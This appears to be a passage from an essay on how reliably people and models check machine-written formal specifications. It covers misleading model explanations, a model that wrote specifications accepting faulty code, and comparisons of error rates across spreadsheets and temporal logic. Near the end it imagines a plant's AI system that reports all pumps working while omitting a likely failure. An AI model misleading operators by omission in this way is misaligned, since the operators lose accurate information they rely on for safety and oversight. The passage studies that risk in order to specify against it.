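Explanations written by the model gave no overall benefit in the experiment. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. The participants varied widely in experience, and many were probably not specification specialists. Specialists might do better, but the capture-the-flag experiment is a reason not to assume this.

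A second model could help narrow the search for errors by reviewing the specification. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that models were 64% accurate at detecting errors in generated specifications and flagged too many. The paper suggests using models to pick out likely problems for people to examine.

Letting a model derive a specification from the code that the specification is supposed to check is riskier. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models sometimes wrote specifications that accepted faulty programs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 of these because the faulty code had misled it, and another 25 that were too weak. An expert who reads such a specification alongside the code may wrongly conclude that both are right because they agree.

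### From spreadsheets to logic

Panko describes a "Grand Unification" in the 1980s, when researchers in different fields found that people made errors at nearly the same rate on tasks of similar complexity. This finding is the best reason to expect results on spreadsheets and code to carry over to logic. The error rates of 1.4% and 4.3% for machine-written specifications add only weak support. They fall within the usual human range of 1% to 5%, but machines wrote most of the text, and the specifications had been through several rounds of checks before anyone counted the errors.

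It is hard to decide which tasks are similarly complex. A spreadsheet formula typically calculates one number from a few others, while a clause in temporal logic can constrain an endless sequence of states. A spreadsheet also displays its result immediately, so an absurd total may alert its author, but a logic formula has no result to look at until someone runs a tool or tries an example. Both differences suggest a higher error rate in logic, as the LTL surveys found. But a model checker can explore far more cases than anyone could try by hand in a spreadsheet, so fewer errors might remain at the end of the whole process.

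The experts who checked machine-written mathematics could also compare the Lean version with a paper or a textbook, an advantage that people specifying an AI system often lack. The chemical company has a similar advantage with the rule that the temperature must stay below 90 degrees, because its engineers know what temperature means and can measure it.

The company has no such standard for the rule that the AI system must not mislead the plant's operators. Suppose the system reports that all the pumps are working but doesn't mention that one is likely to fail tomorrow. One expert might write a clause that forbids only false reports, and another might write one that also forbids leaving out important warnings. Neither would have made a logical error. To choose between the clauses, the company would have to ask the operators what they need to know, and most of them probably can't read temporal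 logic.
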